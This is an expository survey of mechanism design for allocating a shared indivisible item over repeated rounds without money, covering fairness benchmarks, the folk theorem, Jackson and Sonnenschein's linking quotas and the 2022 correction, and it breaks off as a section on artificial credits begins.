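# Allocating a shared item repeatedly without payments when agents' values are independent across rounds

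## Why sharing one item without payments is hard

Repeated allocation without payments is a problem in mechanism design, the part of game theory that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people with private information to a good outcome. Several parties repeatedly want the same indivisible item, such as an hour on a telescope, a computing slot, or a truckload of donated food, but only one can have it at a time. Each party knows how badly it needs the item today, but the others do not, and whoever runs the scheme is not allowed to charge for it.

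The reasons for ruling out money differ from case to case. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, mention shared computing, where payments may be inconvenient, and conference rooms inside an organisation, where they would be awkward. In some medical settings payments cause controversy. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* by Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a telescope shared by several research labs. No single lab owns it, so none has an obvious right to sell time on it. The simplest substitute for a price is to take turns. But Csóka (2026) points out in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* that a fixed rotation protects access while ignoring how much users value different dates. For example, a lab whose usual turn is Friday would still get Friday even if it needed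 the telescope on Tuesday to observe a supernova.

### The model

There are n agents who want the item and may misreport how much they want it. A planner commits in advance to a mechanism, the rules that turn their reports into awards. At the start of each round, every agent learns its own value for that round's item, a number between zero and some fixed upper limit. The agents then send reports, and the planner awards the item to one of them or to nobody. The winner's utility for the round is its value, everyone else's is zero, and utilities add up across rounds.

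Each agent's values are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) across rounds, which means that every round's value is a new draw from the same distribution. Different agents may have different distributions, and one agent's values carry no information about another's. Because an agent's need in one round is unrelated to its need in any other, the planner cannot detect a lie by comparing a report with earlier ones. The planner can only check how often an agent makes each kind of report. An agent that should have urgent needs half the time but reports them in nine rounds out of ten is almost certainly lying, though the planner cannot tell in which rounds. The agents don't know their own future values either.

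Commitment matters because the planner will later have reasons to break its promises. An agent might get the item today by agreeing to go without it next week. If that agent then turns out to need the item most next week, a planner who cares about total value would want to give it the item anyway. Agents who foresee this would not take the agreement seriously.

The planner usually aims to maximise the sum of the agents' utilities. Mechanisms are compared with the first-best, which gives the item each round to the agent who values it most, as if values were public. A mechanism's welfare gap is the average value per round that it loses relative to the first-best. Adding up utilities is disputable when there is no money in which to compare them, and Lin and colleagues regard total value as ill-defined here for that reason. Some of the literature therefore compares each agent's utility with its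 own benchmark. One such benchmark is the agent's ideal utility, which is what it would get by winning exactly its favourite rounds, up to its allotted fraction. Another is its fair floor, which is what it would get from efficient sharing among copies of itself.

Computer scientists usually trace the model to a 2009 paper by Guo, Conitzer and Reeves. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does too, but the same four researchers credit Guo and Conitzer (2010) in their paper on competitive subsidies. In some versions of the model, the value distributions are common knowledge and only the draws are private; in others, the planner does not know the distributions either.

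### Why a single round fails

Suppose there is only one round, and let P(r) be an agent's chance of winning if it reports r, averaged over what the others might report. If the agent's true value is v, its expected utility is v × P(r). For any positive v, the agent does best with a report that makes P(r) as large as possible, whether it barely wants the item or desperately needs it.

Truthful reporting can then be optimal only if P, the agent's chance of winning, is the same for every positive value. The agent's expected utility is then P times its average value, which the planner could deliver without asking for reports. So the planner can do no better than give the item to the agent with the highest expected value, or draw lots if the expected values are equal. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) write in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* that such reports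 "carry virtually no information".

A single round can achieve the first-best when an agent sometimes has no use for the item. An agent with value zero loses nothing by saying so, and the planner can then give the item to someone else. Suppose one agent's value is either zero or between 5 and 10, and another's never exceeds 5. The planner achieves the first-best by offering the item to the first agent and passing it to the second if the first declines. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that one round suffices only in hierarchies of this sort, or when one agent's value is always at least as high as everyone else's.

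Payments would remove this difficulty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. Bidding above its true value changes the result only when another bid exceeds that value, and the bidder then pays more than the item is worth to it. Bidding below its true value risks losing the item when the price would have been worth paying. Truthful bidding is therefore optimal whatever the others do, and the item goes to the agent who values it most. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends this pricing rule to more complicated choices, would achieve the first-best in every round here if agents could pay.

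### Two agents and two values

A small example shows the size of the problem. Two agents each value the item at 5 or 1 with equal probability. Their values are drawn afresh every round, independently of each other, so the four combinations are equally likely.

| Values of the two agents | Probability | Value under the first-best | Average value under a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1/4 | 5 | 5 |
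| 5 and 1 | 1/4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 5 | 1/4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average per round | | 4 | 3 |

The first-best allocation yields 4 per round on average, 2 for each agent. A lottery or a fixed rotation yields 3, because the winner's value is an average draw. The difference of 1 comes entirely from the half of rounds in which the agents' values differ. Asking the agents for their values does not help if there is only one round. If a planner promises the item to the agent with the higher report and breaks ties with a coin toss, both agents report 5 and the coin always decides. In a second-price auction, the agents would report truthfully, because an agent with value 1 who bid 5 against a rival's 5 would win half the time and pay 5 for something worth 1.

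### How repetition helps

If the same agents meet again, the planner can lower an agent's future chances of winning when it claims the item today, instead of charging it a price.

Suppose one agent in the example reports truthfully, the higher report wins and a coin flip settles ties. The other agent then wins with probability 3/4 if it reports "high" and 1/4 if it reports "low". The extra 1/2 chance of winning is worth 0.5 to the agent when its value is 1, and 2.5 when its value is 5. So if reporting "high" lowers its expected later utility by an amount between 0.5 and 2.5, the agent will report "high" when its value is 5 and "low" when its value is 1.

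*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) illustrates the idea with a priority lane and a single token per driver, which allows entry on one of two days. The same device works in the running example with two rounds. Each agent gets one token, an agent who plays its token beats one who does not, and a coin flip breaks ties. An agent who still has its token in the second round plays it whatever its value, because the token has no other use. Suppose the rival plays its token in the first round only if its value is 5. An agent who saves its own token then raises its chance of winning the second round from 1/4 to 3/4. The second item is worth 3 on average, so saving the token is worth 1.5. Playing it in the first round is worth 2.5 if the agent's value is 5 and only 0.5 if its value is 1, so the agent does best by following the same rule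 as its rival. When both follow this rule, the first round yields the full 4 and the second yields 3, as a lottery would. The average is 3.5, which recovers half of what the lottery lost.

The arithmetic also shows the temptations that every mechanism of this kind has to manage. If claiming the item gives up too little future value (below 0.5 here), agents exaggerate their need. If it gives up too much (above 2.5), an agent stays silent even when it needs the item badly, because it would rather save its entitlement for a more valuable later round. Near the end of a finite scheme, there is little future value left to give up, so agents spend whatever entitlement remains, even on rounds they don't care about. The artificial credits in Csóka's auction have this property by design, since they have no value at the end and the only reason to save them is to get priority in later rounds.

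Payments would also let the planner punish a false claim without changing who gets the item. Without them, as Balseiro and colleagues stress, the planner must deliver every future promise through allocations alone. This is the main source of difficulty in the theory. To make one agent worse off later, the planner has to give the item to the other more often, sometimes even when the other values it less. Rounds in which both agents value the item equally are useful for this purpose, since the planner can favour either one without reducing the total value.

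### Equilibrium, patience and the last round

The theorems use standard equilibrium concepts. A strategy specifies what an agent will report for every possible value and every history of reports and awards. Strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility, averaged over the values it cannot see, by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Because this condition applies only at the start of the game, an equilibrium can depend on an empty threat, such as a plan to retaliate after an event that never happens, even though retaliating would lower the agent's own utility. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each agent's strategy to remain optimal after every history, including unexpected ones, given sensible beliefs about what the agent has not seen.

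A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Balseiro and colleagues use a demanding version, in which an agent does best by telling the truth in every round, whatever has happened before, as long as the others are truthful. By the revelation principle, the planner can in principle consider only such mechanisms and still achieve any outcome that some mechanism achieves in equilibrium. The planner could ask agents for their values and carry out their equilibrium strategies for them. Lying would then be equivalent to a deviation that was already unprofitable in the original mechanism. The new mechanism may still have other, worse equilibria.

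A mechanism should be judged by how much value its equilibrium delivers, not just by whether it has one. Lin and colleagues observe in their work on robust equilibria that any strategy is an equilibrium under a uniform lottery, because reports have no effect.

That depends on how much the agents value the future. In models with no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. An agent's average utility is (1 − γ) times the sum of its winnings, with those of round t weighted by γ^(t − 1). Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the result on a per-round scale, so the first-best in the running example is still worth 2 to each agent. With γ = 0.98, the current round accounts for 2 per cent of the total weight. The gain of 0.5 from a false "high" then shrinks to 0.01 on the averaged scale, and the planner can cancel it by lowering the agent's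 later utility by about 0.01 per round. With γ = 0.5, the reduction has to be 0.5 per round, a quarter of the agent's first-best utility.

The alternative is a finite horizon of T rounds, all counting equally. Blanchard and Jaillet find that the two settings behave much alike when 1 − γ is roughly 1/T, except for an effect of the final round. No round follows it, so the single-round argument applies in full. In the running example, the expected total in the final round cannot exceed 3, so the welfare gap over T rounds is at least 1/T for any mechanism. The two-round token scheme has a gap of one half, which equals this lower bound.

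### What the folk theorem settles

Economists had good reason to expect that patience would solve the problem in the limit. The folk theorem, a family of results on repeated games, applies far beyond sharing one item. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a standard version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* for games of complete information, in which players know one another's payoffs. If players are sufficiently patient, a perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game can produce any individually rational outcome, meaning one that gives each player at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. This requires that there be only two players or that the set of possible payoffs be rich enough to reward and punish players separately. Players who deviate lose the others' cooperation afterwards, and patient players care enough about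 that loss to be deterred.

Private values need a stronger result, since nobody can see whether a report was honest. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) covers games in which players observe only a public outcome that imperfectly signals the underlying actions. Its central condition is that one player's deviation can be distinguished from another's by its effect on public outcomes. The paper lists mechanism design among its applications. Balseiro and colleagues note that, for a finite set of possible values, the theorem implies that agents can get payoffs arbitrarily close to those under efficient allocation when γ is close enough to 1. In the running example, each agent's payoff can be made as close to 2 as desired.

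The theorem establishes that a nearly efficient mechanism exists, but it does not give the planner an explicit set of rules to run. A simple rule such as "the highest report wins" does not solve this problem, because the reporting strategies that would sustain near-efficiency under it appear hard to describe.

The folk theorem also gives no threshold for how patient agents must be. *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?* (Hörner and Takahashi, 2016) studies how quickly the gap between equilibrium payoffs and the theorem's limit shrinks in general repeated games with finitely many actions. The gap shrinks at least as fast as the square root of 1 − γ when players observe one another's actions, and at least as fast as the fourth root when they see only noisy public signals. In the worst cases, it shrinks no faster than these rates. Part of the reason is that punishment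 can hurt the punishers too, so it must last long enough to deter but not so long that they would rather stop. At γ = 0.98, the square root is about 14 per cent and the fourth root about 38 per cent. These figures are rough indications of scale, not predicted losses, because each rate comes with an unknown constant and many games converge faster. But they are far enough apart that efficiency in the limit is a poor guide for a planner whose agents have limited patience.

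## How efficiency and fairness are measured

The first-best and the welfare gap depend on adding up agents' utilities. Without money, this is disputable because an agent's choices show only how its own rounds compare with one another. Csóka (2025) notes in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* that multiplying all of one agent's utilities by a positive constant describes the same situation in a different unit.

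The unit in which agents express their values can decide who gets the item. Suppose the second agent in the running example expresses its values as 0.5 and 0.1 instead of 5 and 1. Its good rounds are still worth five times as much to it as its bad ones, but the first agent's lowest value, 1, now exceeds the second agent's highest. The first-best therefore gives the first agent the item in every round, for a total of 3 per round, and the second agent gets nothing. If the planner instead favoured whichever agent was having a good round, with a coin toss for ties, the first agent would get 2 per round and the second 0.2, for a total of only 2.2. Excluding the second agent may be right if it really benefits so much less from the item, but is hard to defend if it has just used a smaller scale. The planner cannot tell these two cases apart from the reports.

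Total value is easier to justify as a measure when all agents have the same value distribution and equal claims to the item. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, treat values as comparable in that case and accept the total as a reasonable goal. Elsewhere they use a share-based benchmark, which compares each agent's utility with that agent's own threshold.

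Share-based thresholds are common in the wider study of fair division. *The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* (2026) names the maximin share as the standard one. It is the most an agent could guarantee itself by dividing the goods into one bundle per agent and receiving the worst bundle. With two agents and a single item, one bundle is always empty, so the maximin share is zero. When the item is allocated repeatedly, the planner can set more useful thresholds by entitling each agent to a fraction of the rounds. This fraction is the agent's fair share α, and all agents' shares add to 1.

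### Ideal utility

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019), in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, introduced ideal utility, drawing on earlier work on bargaining. Imagine that an agent has no competitors and gets the item whenever it asks, but may ask in at most a fraction α of rounds. Let V be its random value and ρ(v) the probability that it asks when its value is v. Its ideal utility is

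v*(α) = max E[V ρ(V)], subject to E[ρ(V)] ≤ α,

where the maximum is over all possible rules ρ for asking.

The agent does best by asking for the item in the rounds where its value is highest, up to its share α of all rounds. If the share covers only some of the rounds with a given value, the agent asks at random among them. In the running example with α = 1/2, it asks whenever its value is 5 and never when it is 1, which gives an average of 2.5 per round. With α = 0.6, it also asks in a fifth of its low-value rounds, which raises the average to 2.6. Asking in all the low-value rounds would add only 0.5 to the original 2.5.

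Rotation gives agents little of their ideal utility when they rarely need the item. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, consider n agents with equal shares, each of whom has a use for the item in only one round in n. An agent's turn then coincides with its need only one time in n, so rotation gives it 1/n of its ideal utility, or 10 per cent with ten agents.

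An agent's ideal utility is defined without regard to what the other agents want. Banerjee and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent's benchmark does not change with its rivals' behaviour. It also means that it may be impossible to give all agents their ideal utilities at once, since two agents can favour the same rounds.

### Why no planner can give everyone the ideal

Suppose n agents have equal shares, and each values the item at 1 with probability 1/n and at 0 otherwise. Each agent wants the item in exactly its fair share of rounds, so its ideal utility is 1/n, and the n ideal utilities add up to 1.

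In any given round, the chance that nobody wants the item is (1 − 1/n)^n. In all other rounds, the award produces a value of at most 1. The total per round therefore cannot exceed 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n under any rule. If every agent received at least a fraction λ of its ideal utility, the total would be at least λ. It follows that

λ ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

The limit is 0.75 for two agents and about 0.65 for ten. As the number of agents grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. On average, one agent wants the item in each round, but with many agents, nobody wants it in about 37 per cent of rounds, and several agents compete for it in others.

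This argument does not depend on agents lying. In their work on robust equilibria, Lin and colleagues note that it applies even to a planner who knows every future value before the first round. They also extend it to unequal shares by letting each agent want the item with probability equal to its share, α. The limit is then 1 minus the product of (1 − α) across all agents, which is never below 1 − 1/e. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.91.

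*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows that all-or-nothing values that match the share in this way are the hardest case for this benchmark. An agent with any other distribution can act like an all-or-nothing agent by treating its top α fraction of rounds as "on" and the rest as "off". It then wins the same fraction of its favourite rounds, and so gets at least the same fraction of its ideal utility.

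The limit is much higher for many other distributions. Fikioris and colleagues call worst-case results of this kind brittle, because the example works only if the probability of wanting the item exactly equals the share. If each of many agents wanted the item twice as often as its share allowed, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.86. With ten agents whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, it would be about 0.96. So a planner who knows nothing about the distributions can promise at most 0.63, but that figure is a poor estimate of what agents with ordinary distributions could get.

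How much an agent can expect also depends on whether the agents' values are independent of one another. Lin and colleagues contrast ideal utility with the AnyPrice Share, a benchmark for one-off division that allows for the worst possible preferences among the other agents. If an agent wants one item in n and everyone else may want the same ones, it can count on only about 1/n of the items it wants. When the agents' needs arise independently, it can hope for about 63 per cent of them.

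### The fair floor

The fair floor benchmark accounts for competition by treating an agent as if it shared the item with copies of itself. With n equal shares, the first-best total would be the expected maximum of n draws from the agent's value distribution, and each copy would get 1/n of that total.

To extend this to unequal shares, Csóka works with ranks. Let D be the agent's value distribution and Q its quantile function, so that Q(0.9) is the value that separates the agent's top 10 per cent of rounds from the rest. An agent whose value today has rank u beats n − 1 independent copies of itself with probability u^(n − 1). Replacing n by 1/α gives

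φ(α, D) = ∫ Q(u) u^(1/α − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The formula multiplies the agent's value at each rank by its chance of winning at that rank. With a share of 1/2, an agent at its median value wins half the time. With a share of 1/10, it wins about once in 500 such rounds, because the formula concentrates a small share on the agent's most valuable rounds. If an agent's value never changes, no round is worth more than another, so its floor is its share α times that value.

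Csóka's weighted-rank rule shows that a planner can deliver every agent's floor at once, even when the agents differ. The planner converts each agent's value into a rank R between 0 and 1 within that agent's own distribution, and gives the item to the agent with the highest R^(1/α). If a value has positive probability, the planner draws its rank at random from the matching range. In the running example, a value of 1 gets a rank below 1/2 and a value of 5 gets one above 1/2.

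Suppose agent i has rank r. It beats agent j if j's rank is below r^(α_j/α_i), which happens with probability r^(α_j/α_i) because ranks are uniformly distributed. The chance of beating every other agent is the product of these probabilities. The other agents' shares add up to 1 − α_i, so the product is r^((1 − α_i)/α_i) = r^(1/α_i − 1). This is the winning chance in the formula, so every agent gets its floor. The chance averages α_i over all ranks, so each agent also wins its fair share of rounds.

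When the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the rule adjusts the rank of the agent with the larger share so that it has the same distribution as the better of two independent draws. The rule then compares this adjusted rank with a single draw from the other agent.

The rule tests feasibility but would fail as a mechanism, because it uses the agents' true values and every agent would claim to be at their highest rank. A later section covers the strategies that secure the floor in practice. Csóka (2025) also proves that if a formula depends only on an agent's own share and distribution, and a planner can deliver it in every possible group, then it can exceed the floor in some cases only if it falls below the floor in others. When n identical agents have equal shares, their floors already add up to the whole first-best total, so a planner cannot guarantee all of them more.

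### Two worked cases

The table compares the benchmarks for two agents with equal shares, first when their values are uniform between 0 and 1 and then in the running example.

| Utility per agent per round | Uniform values | Values of 5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Fair floor | 1/3 | 2 |
| Ideal utility | 3/8 | 2.5 |

Under rotation, an agent wins half the rounds at its average value. The floor is half of the first-best total. In the running example, that total is 4, so the floor is 2. For uniform values, the expected maximum of two draws is 2/3, so the floor is 1/3 per round. An agent gets its ideal utility by winning every round in which its value is above 1/2. These are half of all rounds and are worth 3/4 on average, so the ideal utility is 3/8 per round.

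In both cases the agents are identical, so the floor equals each agent's share of the first-best. The first-best gives each agent 89 per cent of its ideal utility with uniform values and 80 per cent in the running example, so a mechanism that gives each agent 80 per cent in the running example achieves the first-best.

Several mechanisms in this literature guarantee half of ideal utility, which is 1.25 in the running example. Rotation gives 1.5 in that example, and agents don't have to report anything or strategize. The guarantee is still valuable because it holds for every distribution, including those in which agents rarely need the item, where rotation does very badly.

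### How far everyone could rise above the floor

The usual measure of efficiency lost to strategic behaviour is the price of anarchy, the highest possible total utility divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Adding utilities across agents requires a common unit, so Csóka replaces this measure with a Pareto price of anarchy. A set of utilities has a Pareto price of anarchy of at most λ if no feasible allocation gives every agent more than λ times its current utility. Rescaling one agent's values multiplies both sides of that agent's comparison by the same factor, so the choice of units doesn't matter.

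No allocation can give every agent more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times its fair floor. Under any allocation, the agents' fractions of the rounds add up to at most 1, so at least one agent wins no more than its fair share. That agent's utility cannot exceed its ideal utility, which is at most e/(e − 1) times its floor. Csóka lowers this limit to 1.283 by a much longer argument. If a mechanism gives every agent at least its floor in equilibrium, its Pareto price of anarchy is therefore at most 1.283.

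The floors can leave room for improvement because the weighted-rank rule sometimes gives the item to an agent that has no use for it. Suppose two agents each have a share of 1/2. One always values the item at 1, and the other values it at 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their floors are 0.5 and 0.375, which add up to 0.875, although the item could produce a value of 1 in every round. If the planner instead gave the second agent the item in six-sevenths of the rounds in which that agent values it at 1, and gave the first agent the item in all other rounds, both would get about 1.14 times their floor.

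The first agent would then win 57 per cent of the rounds, more than its fair share. If no agent may exceed its share on average, Csóka's limit falls from 1.283 to 1.147. It falls because the restriction removes some of the alternatives, so the floor is closer to the best of those that remain. The lower limit therefore does not mean that agents are better off.

The possible gain may be small in less extreme cases. In Csóka's example, three agents have values that all average 8 but vary by different amounts, and one allocation gives each agent about 3 to 5 per cent more than its floor. The 1.283 limit applies only to improvements that all agents share. A single agent can exceed its floor by much more if the others get less, and the floor does not determine how to divide any surplus.

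### Where the shares come from

Ideal utility and the fair floor both take the fair shares as given, so neither measures whether the shares themselves are fair. Suppose an agent in the running example had a share of only 1/10. Its ideal utility would be 0.5, and its fair floor would be almost the same, because it would nearly always win its few rounds at a value of 5. A planner who delivered that floor would give the agent more than 99 per cent of its ideal utility and 100 per cent of its fair floor, but only a quarter of what an equal share would bring.

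Banerjee and colleagues say the shares express each agent's priority and are set before the mechanism starts. Fikioris and colleagues mention research labs of different sizes, which might need an instrument for different amounts of time. They also say that when values are comparable and the planner knows the distributions, the planner can choose the shares that produce the highest total value, assuming each agent can win its favourite rounds up to its share. But this brings back the original problem. If the second agent's values are 0.5 and 0.1, the first agent's worst rounds are worth more than the second agent's best, so the calculation gives the first agent a share of 1 and the second a share of 0.

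## Theorems on quotas and credits when value distributions are known

A planner who knows how often each agent needs the item can hold the agent's reports to that frequency. In the running example, each agent has a value of 5 in about half of rounds, so the planner can require it to report "high" in exactly half of them. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) showed that such quotas remove almost all of the loss from private information. The result, published in *Econometrica* in 2007, also covers voting and bargaining.

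They name two forerunners. In 1982, Townsend studied a person who shares risk with a partner and is tempted to claim a bad year every year. He found that capping the number of such claims leads to a nearly efficient outcome. In 1992, McAfee had agents take turns choosing from a set of objects, which comes close to full efficiency when there are many objects.

### The linking mechanism

The mechanism links T copies of the same decision. In its basic form, each agent learns its values for all T rounds before reporting anything.

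The planner begins with a target rule, such as "the highest value wins and a coin settles ties". The rule must be ex ante Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise one agent's expected utility, calculated before anyone learns any values, without lowering another's. The planner then multiplies the probability of each value by T to find how often each agent should report it, rounding where necessary. Each agent submits T reports that use every value exactly that many times. The planner applies the target rule to each round as if the reports were true.

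Under such a quota, an agent cannot exaggerate its value in one round without understating it in another. Suppose an agent in the running example reports "high" in a round worth 1 and then, to meet the quota, reports "low" in a round worth 5. As before, it gains 0.5 from the false "high" and loses 2.5 from the false "low", whatever the rival reports.

The general argument relies on the target rule being efficient. Suppose an agent could gain by reporting its true values in a shuffled order across several rounds. If the other agents treat all rounds alike, the shuffle does not change their expected utility, because they face the same mix of reports. The planner could then build the shuffle into the target rule and make one agent better off without making anyone worse off, which contradicts the rule's efficiency.

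The argument requires no common unit of utility. Suppose one agent states its values as 0.5 and 0.1, as in the previous section. Giving the item to whichever agent is having a good round doesn't maximise the sum of the stated values, but it is ex ante efficient, so the planner can adopt it as the target. The theorem provides no basis for choosing between that rule and one that always favours the agent with the larger stated values.

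### Equilibria and coalitions

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that for every T there is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which agents are approximately truthful, lying roughly as little as the quota permits. As T grows, the chance that any given round's outcome differs from the target falls to zero.

They also prove that an agent who is approximately truthful secures nearly its target utility whatever the others do. The running example shows why. If neither agent could report anything, a coin would decide all 100 rounds and each agent would expect a total utility of 150. Each of the rival's 50 "high" reports lowers the agent's chance of winning by 1/2, in a round worth 3 to it on average. Because the rival cannot see the agent's values, these reports lower the agent's expected total by 75 wherever the rival places them. A rival trying to do harm therefore does no more damage than an honest one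 with the same 50 reports. The agent's own 50 "high" reports add 125 if they all fall on rounds worth 5, which brings its total to 200, or 2 per round, its first-best utility.

In every equilibrium, each agent gets at least about its target utility, because it can secure that much by being approximately truthful. Since the target is efficient, one agent could get more than its target only if another got less. All equilibria therefore lead to nearly the same utilities. Folk theorems, by contrast, generally allow large sets of inefficient equilibria, as Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) point out in the extended version of their paper.

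With three or more agents, the basic mechanism is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose three agents each have values of 5 or 1 with equal probability, and two of them coordinate so that exactly one of them reports "high" in every round. Both still meet their quotas, but the third agent never has a round in which both rivals report "low", so its average utility falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

To prevent this, the planner also checks reports jointly. For the rounds in which one agent reported a given value, it compares the others' combinations of reports with what independent agents would produce. If the difference is too large, the planner finds the smallest group that accounts for it and replaces that group's reports with random ones that satisfy the same quotas. Choosing the smallest group avoids penalising honest agents along with the colluders. With this check, the most that any coalition member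 can gain vanishes as T grows.

### The 2022 correction

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) defined an approximately truthful strategy as one with the fewest false reports that the quota allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) showed in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* that an equilibrium in such strategies need not exist when there are three or more possible values. The original proof showed only that agents never shuffle their true values among rounds, so they could still make more false reports than the quota requires.

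Their counterexample has one agent and an abstract choice among three options, but the difficulty also arises with a single item. Suppose values are 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability, T is 3, and an agent must report each value once. Its actual values are 1, 1 and 3. Reporting 1, 5 and 3 would take only one lie. But the agent would rather report 1, 3 and 5, which takes two, because its highest report then goes to the round worth 3 to it instead of a round worth 1.

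Ball and colleagues loosen the definition so that an agent with m possible values may lie up to m − 1 times as often as the quota makes unavoidable. For any fixed m, the unavoidable fraction of lies shrinks to zero as T grows, so m − 1 times that fraction does too. The whole theorem is correct under this definition, including the claims about all equilibria and about coalitions. With two values, as in the running example, the factor is 1 and the definitions coincide. With a hundred values the factor is 99, and the bound is weak unless T is very large.

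### One hundred rounds of the running example

Suppose T is 100 and each agent must report "high" 50 times. An honest agent will rarely have exactly 50 values of 5. The number of 5s has variance 100 × 1/4 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Its average distance from 50 is about 4. An agent with 54 high values must report "low" in four of those rounds, and an agent with 46 must report "high" in four rounds when its value is 1.

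A false report reduces total value by 1 on average. Suppose an agent reports "low" when its value is 5. If the rival's value is also 5, the rival gets the item and nothing is lost. If the rival's value is 1, a coin flip decides, and the expected loss is 2 because half the time the item goes to the rival, who values it 4 less. A false "high" causes the same average loss. The two agents together make about eight false reports, so they lose about 8 out of a first-best total of 400, compared with 100 under a lottery.

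Each agent's average number of false reports grows in proportion to √T, like the standard deviation, and is about 0.4√T for large T. About 0.4/√T of each agent's reports are therefore false, and the welfare gap is twice that fraction.

| Rounds (T) | Average false reports per agent | Fraction of its reports | Welfare gap per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 9% | 0.18 |
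| 100 | 4 | 4% | 0.08 |
| 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.008 |

Halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. With only two rounds, the quota works like the single token described earlier. In a similar example in the extended version of the paper, two people vote on two proposals, and each may feel strongly or weakly about either one. Asking each person to mark one proposal as more important halves the probability of a wrong decision, compared with two separate votes.

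Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the loss is of order 1/√T in general and note that it is often smaller. Allowing a richer set of reports can sometimes reduce it much further. In *A note on linked bargaining*, Cohn adds reports to a mechanism for a buyer and a seller who trade many items at once, and the loss then shrinks exponentially in the number of items. Exponential rates are impossible when an item arrives each round and the number of rounds is finite. Blanchard and Jaillet find them only with an infinite horizon, which avoids the inefficiency of a last round.

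### When values arrive one at a time

A research lab does not know in January which nights it will need the telescope in November. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore describe a version that runs over time, in which an agent who has used up its quota of reports for a value cannot report that value again. They prove that if T is large enough, and γ is close enough to 1 for that T, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium gives each agent almost its target utility.

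This change has little effect on the running example if all rounds count equally. Suppose an agent reports truthfully until it runs out of either "high" or "low" reports, then makes whatever reports remain. If it runs out of "high" reports first, every later value of 5 produces a false "low". The number of false reports equals the number of high values in excess of 50, just as it would if the agent had known all its values in advance. The agent still makes about 4 false reports, and the welfare gap is still 0.08.

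But the false reports now come at the end. On average, about eight rounds remain when the agent runs out of one kind of report, and its reports in those rounds carry no information. A lab with an urgent need in round 97 may be unable to report it.

Truthful reporting is still optimal in this special case. An agent whose value is 5 has no reason to save a "high" report, because no later round can be worth more, and an agent whose value is 1 cannot do worse by waiting. With more than two values, the agent has to weigh today's need against needs it can only guess at. Suppose an agent's values are uniform between 0 and 1 and it may report "high" once in three rounds, so that "high" ought to mean a value in the top third, above 0.67. Suppose also that the report raises its chance of winning by the same amount in each round. The calculation runs backwards:

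- In the last round, the agent uses the report whatever its value is. This is worth 0.5 on average.
- In the second round, it uses the report if its value is above 0.5. Having the report at this stage is worth 0.625 on average.
- In the first round, it uses the report only if its value is above 0.625.

The agent becomes less selective each round, and if it still has a claim in the last round, it uses it even if it values the item little. It never uses the truthful cutoff of 0.67. The round it picks is worth 0.695 on average, compared with 0.75 if it had known all three values from the start.

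Impatience gives an agent another reason to lie. Let γ be 0.98 and T be 100, and suppose an agent in the running example has a value of 1 in the first round. A false "high" gains it 0.5 immediately. The loss comes later, typically around round 92, when the agent runs out of "high" reports one round sooner or has an extra "low" report to place. Utility then counts for only 16 per cent of what it counts for in the first round. Even if the agent has to give up a "high" when its value is 5, it loses only about 0.4 in first-round terms. So it lies in the first round, although the quota would have let it tell the truth.

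The planner could shorten the scheme so that the end is never far away, but chance causes larger losses in a short scheme. Setting T at roughly 1/(1 − γ) balances the two problems and suggests a loss proportional to the square root of 1 − γ. Balseiro and colleagues extend quotas to the infinite horizon with discounting and prove that quotas can do no better than this rate. The promise-based mechanism in the next section converges faster. They also note that truthful reporting need not be an equilibrium under quotas and that the actual equilibria are difficult to describe, although all of them approach the first-best as agents become more patient. A planner can therefore predict roughly what patient agents will get, but cannot advise them how to play. The laboratory experiments discussed later address whether real people find good strategies.

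### From payments to credits

A quota is a rigid budget because the agent cannot trade one sort of report for another. Credits are more flexible because the planner can give each agent a stock of them, set a price for each report and let the agent decide how to spend them. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer took these prices from mechanisms that use money. *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* (2016) introduced their auction format. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (2021), which began as a 2017 conference paper, gives two general methods for converting any one-shot mechanism with payments into a repeated one with credits.

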